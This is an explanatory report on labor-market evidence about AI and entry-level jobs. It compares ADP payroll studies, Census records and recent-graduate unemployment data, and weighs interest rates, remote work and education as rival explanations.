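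The economists also had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, score about 7,500 job titles on how much each relies on codified knowledge, which people can learn from books, and on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while experienced workers did better where tacit knowledge matters. AI could plausibly explain this, since new graduates have mostly codified knowledge to offer and language models learn from text. But occupations that need codified knowledge also employ many college graduates, and the pattern for young workers is no longer significant once the economists account for that.

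Geographic differences provide some evidence that AI is a cause. In states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the labor force, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19%, while the decline was smallest in the states with the least use. But the West, which includes California's technology industry, had the largest regional decline, at about 21%, so the pattern may partly reflect where struggling technology companies are located.

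Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be a better test, but ADP's records do not identify the firms. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites two studies that made this comparison with other data and reached different results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, compared with those that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its employees to use AI.

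### Base pay

The ADP records show little difference in base pay by exposure or age, although lower demand for young workers in exposed occupations should also hold down their pay. Average pay can be misleading because when a company stops hiring beginners, its remaining young staff are longer-serving and better paid. The economists therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, inflation-adjusted pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Starting pay for young hires had no obvious relationship with exposure.

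In contrast, Edlich and Slok found slower wage growth and no effect on employment, but they studied workers of all ages. Employment may respond before wages because employers rarely cut salaries and find it easier to leave a position empty than to offer the next recruit less. The ADP figures also leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in high-paying exposed jobs. A technology company could reduce its graduates' total pay considerably without changing their base salary.

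### How well the sample represents the country

Large firms dominate the ADP sample, which includes very few employers with under ten workers. Relative to the country as a whole, the sample overrepresents manufacturing, wholesale trade and exposed occupations, and underrepresents shops and restaurants.

The sample also included only firms that survived for more than five years. Total employment in it rose by 6.3% from November 2022 to June 2026, about twice as fast as national payrolls. This does not necessarily distort the 19% figure, because equally faster growth in exposed and less exposed jobs would leave their ratio unchanged. A bigger concern is that young people may have found exposed jobs at employers outside the sample, such as startups. The economists found similar patterns when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but this does little to address the gap in coverage of small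 employers, few of which use ADP.

The best national comparison is the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the Census Bureau. At ADP firms, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile of occupations than in the least exposed one from 2022 to 2024. In the national survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, which was not statistically different from zero. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, lowers the gap to 1.9 points. The table breaks down the ADP and national estimates for full-time employees by industry.

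| Industry group | Gap at ADP firms | Gap in the national survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Goods-producing industries | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| All industries | −13.2 | −1.9 |

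The two sources' results match closely for professional, information and financial services, the industries most relevant to Amodei's warning. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the national survey shows young people's employment rising in exposed occupations and falling in the least exposed ones. Some young people who would once have done office work at a bank or a software company may now do it at a hospital or a government agency. If so, AI or something else has shifted young workers between industries more than it has changed how many of them are employed.

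Differences in industry mix explain little of the disagreement between the ADP data and the survey. In a rough calculation, adjusting the ADP figures to the national industry mix lowers their gap only from 13 to about 11 points. The survey also has a weighting problem, because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which altered the 2024 weights. Without weights, the survey's overall gap rises from 2.2 to 4.7 points, which still leaves most of the difference between the two sources unexplained.

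The comparison also stops in 2024. By mid-2026, the gap at ADP firms had grown to about 20.5 points, and the study's survey data cannot show whether the same happened in the rest of the country. For now, the 19% shortfall is better evidence about established, mostly large companies than about the whole economy.

### A check with government wage records

Government wage records cover nearly all private employers, including small and new firms that are missing from the ADP sample. Employers report their workers' wages to state agencies every quarter, and the agencies send the records to the Census Bureau, which uses them to link workers to employers (Equitable Growth, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, 2026). The records do not include occupations, so researchers have to measure AI exposure by industry.

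*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses these records to study workers aged 22 to 24. It ranks combinations of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio, by AI exposure. After statistical adjustments, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It stayed stable in less exposed industries. The decline came mainly from reduced hiring, and the pattern appeared in most sectors.

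The result is close to the 15% shortfall at ADP firms in July 2025, even though Tucker used different records and a different definition of exposure. This similarity makes it unlikely that ADP's choice of clients created the pattern. But it does not rule out that young office workers moved from banks to hospitals, which would also lower employment in the most exposed industries.

Tucker found that the hiring rate in exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but the rate is hires divided by employees, and it recovered because there were fewer employees. If an industry normally hires 30 people a year for every 100 young employees, and the 100 become 88, about 26 hires are enough to restore a rate of 30%.

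The timing is harder to explain with AI. Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have reorganized their work around it. The Stanford lab says that, with its broadest set of controls, the decline at ADP firms becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably explain the earlier part. Tucker also found signs of shifts around the start of the pandemic and attributed up to a quarter of the relative decline to interest rates. The wage records confirm that young people's employment fell in exposed industries, but part of the 12% is probably unrelated to AI.

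### The monthly dashboard

The Stanford lab and ADP launched the Canaries Dashboard in June 2026 and update it monthly. It covers about 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022. Each update covers firms with five years of records, so the set of firms changes slightly each month.

ADP Research published the June figures, and its chief economist reported those for July (Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*). All the figures are changes from a year earlier.

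| | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed occupations, all ages | −0.2% | +0.1% |
| Least exposed occupations, all ages | +0.6% | +1.1% |
| Highly exposed occupations, ages 22 to 25 | −4.3% | −3.0% |

In July, employment of young workers in highly exposed occupations was lower than a year earlier for the 34th month in a row. The decline was smaller than in June, but one month is not enough to show that the trend has turned. The lab's update of 21 October describes the same overall pattern, with employment of young workers down since 2022 in the two most exposed quintiles and up in the other three.

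From November 2022 to April 2026, employment of young workers shrank by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Over those 41 months, these rates compound to a shortfall of about 18% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, nearly the same as in the study. The agreement is a check on the arithmetic but not independent evidence, since both figures come from ADP's records.

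The dashboard also shows that employment fell more among young women than among young men, a difference that exposure does not fully explain. The most exposed occupations employ 44% of women and 32% of men. According to the lab's mid-2026 figures, young women's employment in these occupations fell by 5.4% in a year, and young men's by 3.1%. In the least exposed occupations, young women's employment also fell, by 3.6%, while young men's grew by 1.1%. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations was therefore 1.8 percentage points for young women and 4.2 for young men, so much of the recent decline among young women must have some other cause.

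### The possible effect on national unemployment

Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the dashboard's sample in November 2022. If 57% of them worked in the two most exposed quintiles, as in the study, a gap of 21 percentage points in that group would equal about 0.9% of all jobs, or roughly 1.4 million in a country with about 160 million jobs.

If all of those people were unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be about 0.8 percentage points higher. That is close to an upper bound because it assumes that the whole country looks like the ADP sample, that AI caused the entire gap and that none of these young people found other work. If the national gap is a sixth as large, as the Census Bureau survey suggests for 2022 to 2024, the number falls to about 230,000 and the effect on the unemployment rate to less than 0.15 points. The number of unemployed people looking for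 their first job stayed just under 800,000 in 2026, so most of the missing young workers are probably in other jobs or outside the labor force.

Employment is also falling much more slowly than Amodei's forecast for entry-level work requires. In the two most exposed quintiles of occupations, which only approximate white-collar work, employment of young workers was 11% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. If it kept falling by 4% a year, as it did in the year to June 2026, it would be about 24% below its 2022 level in May 2030. To fall to half its 2022 level by then, it would have to shrink by almost 14% a year, more than three times as fast.

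## Unemployment among recent college graduates

Unemployment among recent graduates did not clearly rise in 2026. That summer, 7.3% of bachelor's graduates aged 22 to 25 were unemployed, a rate within the range of the previous four summers. More new graduates should be out of work if companies hire fewer beginners, so this seems to conflict with the 19% shortfall among young workers in AI-exposed occupations. But both findings can be right if most of the young people missing from those occupations found other work.

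### Summer 2026 compared with earlier summers

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses individual records from the household survey through August 2026 to study people aged 22 to 25 who have left school and whose highest degree is a bachelor's. Fairlie and Wu, economists at UCLA, think 2026 may be the first year in which companies used AI widely enough for its effect on this group to be visible. They quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs companies were cutting. If so, studies that end in 2024 or 2025 stop too early to show an effect.

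Most students graduate in May or June, and many are still looking for work over the summer. In earlier years, the unemployment rate for recent graduates was nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year. Comparing July with March would show a sharp rise every year, even if AI had no effect. Fairlie and Wu therefore compare the summer of 2026 with the summers of 2022 to 2025.

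The unemployment rate for recent college graduates was 6.3% in summer 2022, 7.8% in 2024 and 7.3% in 2026, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). In 2026 it rose in June and then started to fall, as it usually does. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that 2026 graduates could face the highest unemployment in years, even without a recession, but the rate had been higher in 2024.

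Whether unemployment among recent college graduates has risen depends on the base year. The 2026 rate was one percentage point higher than in 2022 but half a point lower than in 2024. The summer of 2022 was an unusually good time to graduate because employers were short of staff after the pandemic, and earlier years include the pandemic itself. Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with all four earlier summers rather than relying on one.

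### The two comparison groups

A steady unemployment rate among recent graduates could still hide an effect of AI if everyone else's prospects had improved. Fairlie and Wu therefore also compare recent graduates with graduates aged 30 to 49 and with people their own age without a degree.

Older graduates have a similar education and work in many of the same occupations, but most of them already have a job. If AI allows companies to do without beginners, unemployment should rise much more among recent graduates than among older ones. Young people without degrees are just as inexperienced as recent graduates, but they mostly do other kinds of work. If employers were avoiding inexperienced people in general, unemployment would rise in both young groups, but if AI were taking over junior office work, it should rise more among the graduates.

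Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group. The economists found this both with difference-in-differences and with a version that estimates the gap between the groups separately for each year.

AI may also raise unemployment in the comparison groups, which would hide its effect on recent graduates. Many customer service representatives, for example, have no degree. The comparison with earlier summers avoids this problem but cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the wider economy. Fairlie and Wu call their analysis descriptive and do not make strong claims about cause.

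### Graduates who want a job but are not looking

The official unemployment rate leaves out people who are not searching for work, so it can miss new graduates who are moving to another city or have not started applying. Fairlie and Wu also count people who say they want a job but are not searching, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed".

In the study, counting recent graduates who want a job but are not looking for one adds nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate. For example, if 73 of 1,000 recent graduates in the labor force are unemployed, the official rate is 7.3%. Including another 20 who want a job but are not looking makes the wider rate 93 out of 1,020, or 9.1%. Like the official rate, the wider rate did not rise significantly in summer 2026, so there is no sign that large numbers of graduates had given up looking and dropped out of the official count.

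Even the wider measure misses graduates who went back to university, because the study excludes everyone who is enrolled.

The economists also checked whether unemployment in 2026 was higher among graduates from occupations more exposed to AI or more open to remote work. They found some evidence of a link with remote work but no significant link with AI exposure. The survey records an unemployed person's last occupation, so the check is weakest for people looking for their first job, who have none.

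### How large an effect the study could miss

About 4 million people probably fit the study's definition and are in the labor force. The household survey includes only a little over 1,000 of them in a typical month, which yields about 3,400 interviews over a summer. Many of these are repeat interviews, because the survey returns to most households several months in a row.

On these rough figures, the 95% margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate in summer 2026 could have been from about 6% to 8.5%. The margin is about 1.3 points for the difference between 2026 and the average of the four earlier summers. The comparison with young people without degrees is even less precise, because their rate also has a sampling error.

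The unemployment rate among recent graduates could therefore have risen by a little over one percentage point without being detected. That would mean roughly 50,000 more unemployed graduates, enough to matter to a graduating class, but it would raise the national unemployment rate by only 0.03 points.

By August 2026, nothing on the scale of Amodei's forecast for entry-level work had happened. A collapse in graduate hiring would show clearly in the unemployment rate for recent graduates. If a tenth of the jobs they hold disappeared and nobody found other work, the rate would rise from about 7% to more than 16%.

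### The New York Fed's figures

The best-known regular series on this group is the New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, which covers people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. Its data also come from the household survey. It tracks both unemployment and underemployment, defined as the share of employed graduates in occupations that do not usually require a bachelor's degree.

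Unemployment among recent graduates fell to 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year, while underemployment edged up to 42.5%, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a report by the news site FingerLakes1.com. The second-quarter figures in the table come from *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the skills that employers need. The last column shows the percentage of recent graduates in the labor force who work in occupations that usually require a degree. In the third quarter, 94.8% had a job, and 57.5% of those with jobs worked in such occupations, so the combined figure is 54.5%.

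| Quarter of 2026 | Unemployment | Underemployment | In a degree-level job, per 100 in the labor force |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 5.7% | 41.5% | 55.2 |
| April to June | 5.6% | 42% | 54.8 |
| July to September | 5.2% | 42.5% | 54.5 |

Unemployment fell by half a percentage point over these quarters, but the share of graduates in degree-level jobs did not rise and may have slipped. This suggests that most of the extra jobs didn't require a degree, though all of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. Underemployment is also a crude measure of hardship. The New York Fed cautions that jobs that don't usually require a degree are not necessarily badly paid or unskilled, and some graduates use them to gain experience before moving on.

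The 5.2% rate is lower than the 7.3% that Fairlie and Wu found for the same summer because it includes people aged 26 and 27, who have had more time to find work, and graduates with advanced degrees, who are less often unemployed. The New York series also shows no summer jump, so it evidently smooths out seasonal swings.

Two job seekers interviewed for NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) show how these definitions affect who is counted. Jacqueline Kline, a 25-year-old with a new master's degree, had applied for more than 500 jobs. The New York series includes people like her, but Fairlie and Wu's study excludes people with graduate degrees. Irene Chang, a 21-year-old engineering graduate, had sent about 450 applications and had 19 interviews without an offer. She is too young for either dataset. Both women count in the national unemployment rate as long as they keep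 applying.

### The gap with all workers

Recent graduates used to have a lower unemployment rate than workers overall, but now they have a higher one, as the table shows. The rates for all workers in March 2019 and the third quarter of 2026 are the official national rates.

| Date | Recent graduates | All workers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 3.6% | 3.8% | −0.2 points |
| March 2026 | 5.6% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
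| June 2026 | 5.7% | 4.1% | 1.6 |
| July to September 2026 | 5.2% | 4.1% | 1.1 |

Recent graduates and workers overall still had nearly identical unemployment rates in 2022, according to *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (Zahn, 2026), so most of the gap opened after ChatGPT's release. But *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026), which uses a 12-month average going back to 1990, shows that graduates lost their advantage in early 2019, before either ChatGPT or the pandemic. By early 2026 the gap on that measure was the widest on record. AI cannot have started the reversal, though it may have added to it since 2022.

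Some economists think this comparison is a poor measure of how graduates are doing. Brad Hershbein, a labor economist, calls the attention to it "misleading" in the Upjohn Institute's *How is the job market for new college grads?* (2026). InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, an analysis from Indiana University, notes that older workers are less often unemployed than young ones, so the overall rate falls as the workforce ages, even if nothing changes for graduates. Young people without degrees have also become less likely to be in the labor force, which lowers the overall rate because fewer of them count as unemployed.

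Comparing recent graduates with other people in their twenties avoids the problem of aging. In June 2025, unemployment was 7% among people aged 22 to 27 without a degree and 4.6% among recent graduates, so graduates still had a much lower risk of unemployment. However, the analysis predates the wider gap of early 2026, and the workforce ages too slowly to explain a change of a percentage point or more within a few years.

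The unemployment rate for recent college graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years before, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University. The national rate rose by about 0.8 points over the same period. SIEPR concludes that AI may be contributing to the tough job market for graduates, but that its effect on total employment is probably small. A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt new graduates more than people who already have jobs, so the larger rise among graduates does not by itself show that AI is a cause.

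### Entry-level openings and hiring plans

Figures on entry-level openings are less reliable than the unemployment rate, and they disagree. Handshake, a job site for students, had 15 to 16% fewer listings in 2026 than a year earlier, according to AcademicJobs. The National Association of Colleges and Employers, which surveys companies that recruit on campuses, found in the fall that they expected to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026 than from the previous class. But by spring they expected to hire 5.6% more, as *The Capability Transfer* reports.

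These figures measure different things. One listing can lead to many hires, and a company can move its listings from Handshake to another site without hiring fewer people. The survey records intentions, and the swing of eight percentage points within one school year shows how quickly those can change. The summer's unemployment rate was not unusually high or low, which is consistent with this class finding about as many jobs as earlier ones.

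Employers are also asking for different skills. The association found that 35% of entry-level postings in 2026 required AI skills, but this doesn't show how many entry-level workers companies will need.

The financial software company Ramp and the workforce data firm Revelio Labs studied more than 21,000 American firms from early 2021 to early 2026. At the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level workers grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, told NPR that this is the opposite of what one would expect if AI were replacing entry-level workers.

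His point is reasonable, but fast-growing companies have both the money to buy AI and the need to hire, so they might have hired even more beginners without it. By contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found a sharp fall in junior employment at American companies that adopted AI, so the evidence from individual firms is inconclusive.

In a 2026 survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, 47% of graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field. Applicants rarely learn why a company turned them down, so the survey is better evidence of how worried graduates are than of what employers are doing.

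The EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) attributes recent graduates' unemployment to a low rate of hiring across most industries, not only in technology. It reports that the information industry employs only 2.3% of young graduates. If a tenth of those jobs disappeared and everyone who lost one became unemployed, young graduates' unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. A slump at technology companies can therefore hurt computer science graduates severely while barely changing the rate for graduates as a whole.

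### Fewer exposed jobs without more unemployment

The payroll records used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues count jobs in particular occupations, whereas the unemployment rate counts jobless people looking for any kind of work. If a company decides not to hire a graduate as a junior programmer, the effect on each measure below depends on what the graduate does next.

| What the graduate does instead | Officially unemployed | Unemployed in Fairlie and Wu's wider measure | Underemployed |
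|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps applying | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wants a job but stops looking | No | Yes | No |
| Works in a café | No | No | Yes |
| Trains as a nurse and works as one | No | No | No |
| Starts a master's degree and stops looking | No | No | No |

Employment among people aged 22 to 25 can also fall without a change in their unemployment rate if the age group shrinks, perhaps because of lower immigration.

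In the payroll records, job losses in exposed occupations equaled about 6% of all jobs held by workers aged 22 to 25, but growth in other occupations offset about two thirds of those losses.

The records do not show whether the same people moved from one kind of work to the other, but the best-supported explanation for why unemployment has not risen is that graduates found jobs elsewhere. EPI's second report on the class of 2026 found that 85% of young graduates work in occupations with strong job growth and that underemployment had risen only slightly in three years, so graduates have not moved in large numbers into jobs that need no degree. Many may have gone into teaching, health care, or office work at hospitals and government agencies, where a large Census Bureau survey shows young people's employment growing in occupations exposed to AI.

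Graduates giving up the job search explains less, since the number who had stopped looking did not rise significantly in summer 2026. *All Quiet on the AI Front* summarizes an earlier study by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, which checked whether workers in occupations exposed to AI were leaving the labor force or switching jobs more often. The study used five measures of exposure and found no clear sign of disruption. It covers workers of all ages, however, so it could easily miss a change among people starting their careers.

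Further study is the least certain of these paths. A sharp rise in postgraduate enrollment would lower young people's employment without raising any of the unemployment rates above, and it would look like good news for a year or two.

### The largest possible effect on unemployment

Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the payroll sample. Six percent of that is a little under 0.5% of all jobs, or about 740,000 nationally. If each of those jobs had left someone unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be a little under half a percentage point higher. Including the growth that exposed occupations missed would roughly double that increase. Subtracting the jobs that young people gained elsewhere would cut it to less than 0.15 points.

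Most of those 740,000 people cannot be unemployed recent graduates. Recent graduates' summer unemployment rate rose by one percentage point between 2022 and 2026, which amounts to about 40,000 people. Even if AI caused the entire rise, it would account for only about one in 18 of the missing workers. Some of the others never went to college.

The national decline may also be much smaller. If it is only a sixth as large as in the payroll sample, as the Census Bureau's survey suggests for 2022 to 2024, it would be about 120,000 jobs. If half of the people affected were recent graduates and all of those graduates became unemployed, the unemployment rate for recent graduates would rise by about 1.5 percentage points, close to the smallest increase that Fairlie and Wu could have detected. The two studies would then hardly conflict, even if no one had moved into other jobs.

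Tracking graduates by major could show which explanation is right. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) score each college major by the AI exposure of the occupations its graduates entered before language models spread. They then track changes in which occupations later classes enter. If computer science graduates increasingly became teachers or shop managers, for instance, this method would detect a shift that the unemployment rate would miss.

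## Explanations other than AI for weak entry-level hiring

Since 2022, employers have hired fewer young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Most of these are also office jobs, many require a degree, and many allow people to work from home. Anything else that hurt young office workers after 2022 could therefore look like an effect of AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations by adding controls to their analysis of payroll records. For remote work, for example, they sorted occupations into five groups by how common it is, then compared occupations more and less exposed to AI within each group. If remote work were the cause, occupations in the same group should have fared about equally well.

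The table shows how far employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile lagged growth in the least exposed quintile from November 2022 to June 2026. The economists prefer the sample that starts in 2018 because it shows what happened before the pandemic.

| Control | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
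| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote job ads and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

### Interest rates

Higher interest rates make it more expensive for companies to expand, and companies that aren't expanding need few entry-level workers. The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). ChatGPT came out in the middle of this period.

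Iscenko and Millet (2026), both economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that interest rates explain the decline in entry-level hiring better than AI does. In 238 million job ads collected by the data company Lightcast, they found that ads for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. About 38% of workers in these occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, which the economists consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs. In the least exposed fifth, the share is less than 2%.

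They also doubt that companies could have replaced people with AI so quickly. Nearly half of the decline in young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI first offered a version of ChatGPT with data protection for companies. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months. Google benefits if people don't blame AI for job losses, but anyone can check these dates.

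Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply with estimates by Zens, Böck and Zörner (2020) of how employment in different occupations responded to earlier changes in Fed policy. By these estimates, AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Controlling for rate sensitivity narrows the gap only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The Census Bureau paper *You’re (not) Hired* also found that industries exposed to AI do not react unusually strongly to unexpected rate changes.

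Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates does not settle whether rates explain the weak hiring, because the estimates of sensitivity come from before 2020 and mostly reflect how rates affect industries that produce goods. They may miss a software company that stopped hiring in 2022 because its investors would no longer fund losses. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen add in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that the estimates cover broad groups of occupations and do not distinguish young workers from older ones. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used another proxy for rate sensitivity and found it too weak to rule out an effect of monetary policy.

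Evidence from unemployment benefit records favors interest rates as the explanation. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found that workers in AI-exposed occupations became much more likely to claim benefits after ChatGPT's release, relative to other workers. When they allowed the effect of interest rates to vary with AI exposure, the release itself explained almost none of that increase. But rates stayed high while AI was spreading, so researchers using a statistical model can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

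Swedish researchers writing in ProMarket used timing to separate the effect of higher interest rates from that of ChatGPT. Sweden's central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, so an effect of rates should appear in job ads first. The researchers found little evidence of an effect from ChatGPT.

The biggest problem for the interest rate explanation is that the gap among young American workers was still widening in June 2026, even though rates peaked in 2023 and have since come down.

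### A general slowdown in hiring

Employers can shrink the youngest age group without treating young people differently. Iscenko and Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. For one year, employers neither hire nor lay off anyone. Everyone gets a year older, but no 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. The older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them.

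A milder version of this example could produce a gap that widens for years. If employers cut their hiring of 22-year-olds by 20% and keep it there, the youngest group will be 5% smaller after one year, 10% smaller after two and 20% smaller after four, and then it will stop shrinking. A steadily widening gap therefore means hiring has stayed low, but it is weak evidence that the cause is getting stronger. November 2026 is four years after ChatGPT's release, so a gap that keeps widening through 2027 would be better evidence that hiring is still getting worse.

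A general slowdown can also hit AI-exposed occupations harder. They more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, while many cleaners and freight movers start at 18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at jobs that don't require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21, and found a similar gap in both. The rate at which workers aged out of the youngest group also hadn't changed much. The timing of people's first jobs therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

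A slump confined to technology companies doesn't explain weak entry-level hiring either. Removing computer occupations leaves the Stanford estimate essentially unchanged, and removing technology firms lowers it only slightly.

If AI were replacing beginners in particular, ads for junior jobs should have fallen more than ads for senior ones. Iscenko and Millet found that the two fell in parallel within the occupations most exposed to AI, and that junior ads stabilized sooner. According to Frank and colleagues, New York Fed economists reported a similar result in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?*

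Liu and Webber found no reduction in job ads at the firms and in the industries that had adopted AI most. They concluded that AI had not contributed even modestly to the national slowdown in job postings. But they counted all ads together, so their count would not change if a firm replaced ten junior ads with ten senior ones. Lambert and Schindler (2026) report in *The Broken Ladder* that Hartley and colleagues found small effects on the labor market despite widespread use of AI.

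By contrast, a Dallas Fed analysis of millions of Texas job ads found that after ChatGPT's release, openings fell in occupations whose tasks AI can automate, and existing firms shifted their ads toward less exposed work. But job ads are an imperfect guide to hiring. AI has made them nearly effortless to write, and the Stanford economists cite evidence that employers may now post more jobs they have little intention of filling.

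### Remote work

Beginners learn by watching colleagues and asking them questions, which is harder when everyone works from home. Lambert and Schindler argue that this makes companies less willing to hire them. In their model, a company hires junior workers partly as an investment, because some of them will become more valuable senior workers:

value of a junior = (yearly output − yearly pay + promotion rate × value of a senior) ÷ (discount rate + promotion rate + departure rate)

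Suppose that each year a junior produces $5,000 more than they are paid, after subtracting the cost of senior colleagues' time, and that 25% of juniors are promoted and 15% leave. If a senior is worth $100,000 to the company and the discount rate is 5%, a junior is worth about $67,000. If remote work lowers the promotion rate to 20% and extra supervision uses up the $5,000, that value falls to $50,000. If recruiting costs are the same for both groups and a senior's value doesn't change, the junior share of new hires would fall from 40% to 33%.

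Lambert and Schindler tested the idea on 243 million new hires and 407 million job ads in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Remote work and AI exposure mostly affect the same occupations, so their effects are hard to separate. Rankings of 683 occupations by remote work and by AI exposure have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

When the economists considered AI alone, the junior share of new hires fell by 1.34 percentage points for each standard deviation of AI exposure. When they included remote work, the drop shrank to 0.41 points. The estimate for remote work fell only from 1.69 to 1.42 points when they included AI.

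Lambert and Schindler also looked at companies that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022. The junior share of hires later fell more at these companies than at others with similar exposure to both AI and remote work. They do not rule out large effects of AI on the labor market, and they had no equally good measure of which companies had adopted AI.

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, a New York Fed article by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), reaches a similar conclusion using unemployment data. Average unemployment among college graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while it fell slightly among older graduates. The increase came from occupations that people can do remotely. The economists estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise among young graduates, or roughly 0.4 percentage points. The pattern remained when they held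 AI exposure constant.

Their best evidence on how this happens comes from a Fortune 500 company. It hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and resumed hiring them when the offices reopened, except on teams whose members worked in different places. Interest rates or a general fear of AI would not obviously produce that difference between teams. But this is one company, and the evidence on mentoring comes from its software engineers. The tentative link that Fairlie and Wu found between remote work and graduate unemployment in 2026 is consistent with the company's hiring pattern.

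When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own data, the gap shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also found slower growth in AI-exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which remote work alone doesn't explain.

Both teams use the same AI exposure scores, so the disagreement probably comes from how they measure employment.

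| | Lambert and Schindler | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Online profiles, mostly from LinkedIn, and job ads | ADP payroll records |
| Coverage | Four countries, 2017–2025 | United States, 2018 to June 2026 |
| Who counts as junior | People hired into the two lowest of seven seniority levels | Workers aged 22 to 25 |
| Main outcome | Junior share of new hires | Number of people employed |

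If a bank that used to hire ten 23-year-olds as junior analysts now hires ten 30-year-olds for the same positions, young people's employment falls, but the share of hires in junior positions doesn't change. If the bank instead keeps hiring ten juniors but raises its senior hires from ten to twenty, the junior share falls from 50% to 33%.

To find the source of the disagreement, the Stanford economists followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll records. AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires after they accounted for remote work, so the choice of outcome is probably not the main reason. The remaining possibilities are the data and the definition of "junior", which the Stanford team still had to base on age. A dataset with both age and job level for the same workers would show which matters more.

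The remote-work explanation also has a timing problem. Remote work spread in 2020, but the junior share of hires only began its lasting decline in late 2022. Lambert and Schindler suggest that companies changed their hiring once emergency arrangements became permanent. This is plausible, but allowing for a delay of unspecified length makes the theory harder to disprove.

Remote work and AI may also have combined to weaken entry-level hiring. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work broke junior office jobs into separate digital tasks, which AI could then take over. If so, estimates that control for remote work leave out part of AI's effect.

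### Education

Controlling for the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree changes the Stanford estimate far more than the other controls do. It reduces the gap from 17.9 to 9.1 points, which is only weakly significant. With all three main controls, the gap is 8.0 points and not statistically significant.

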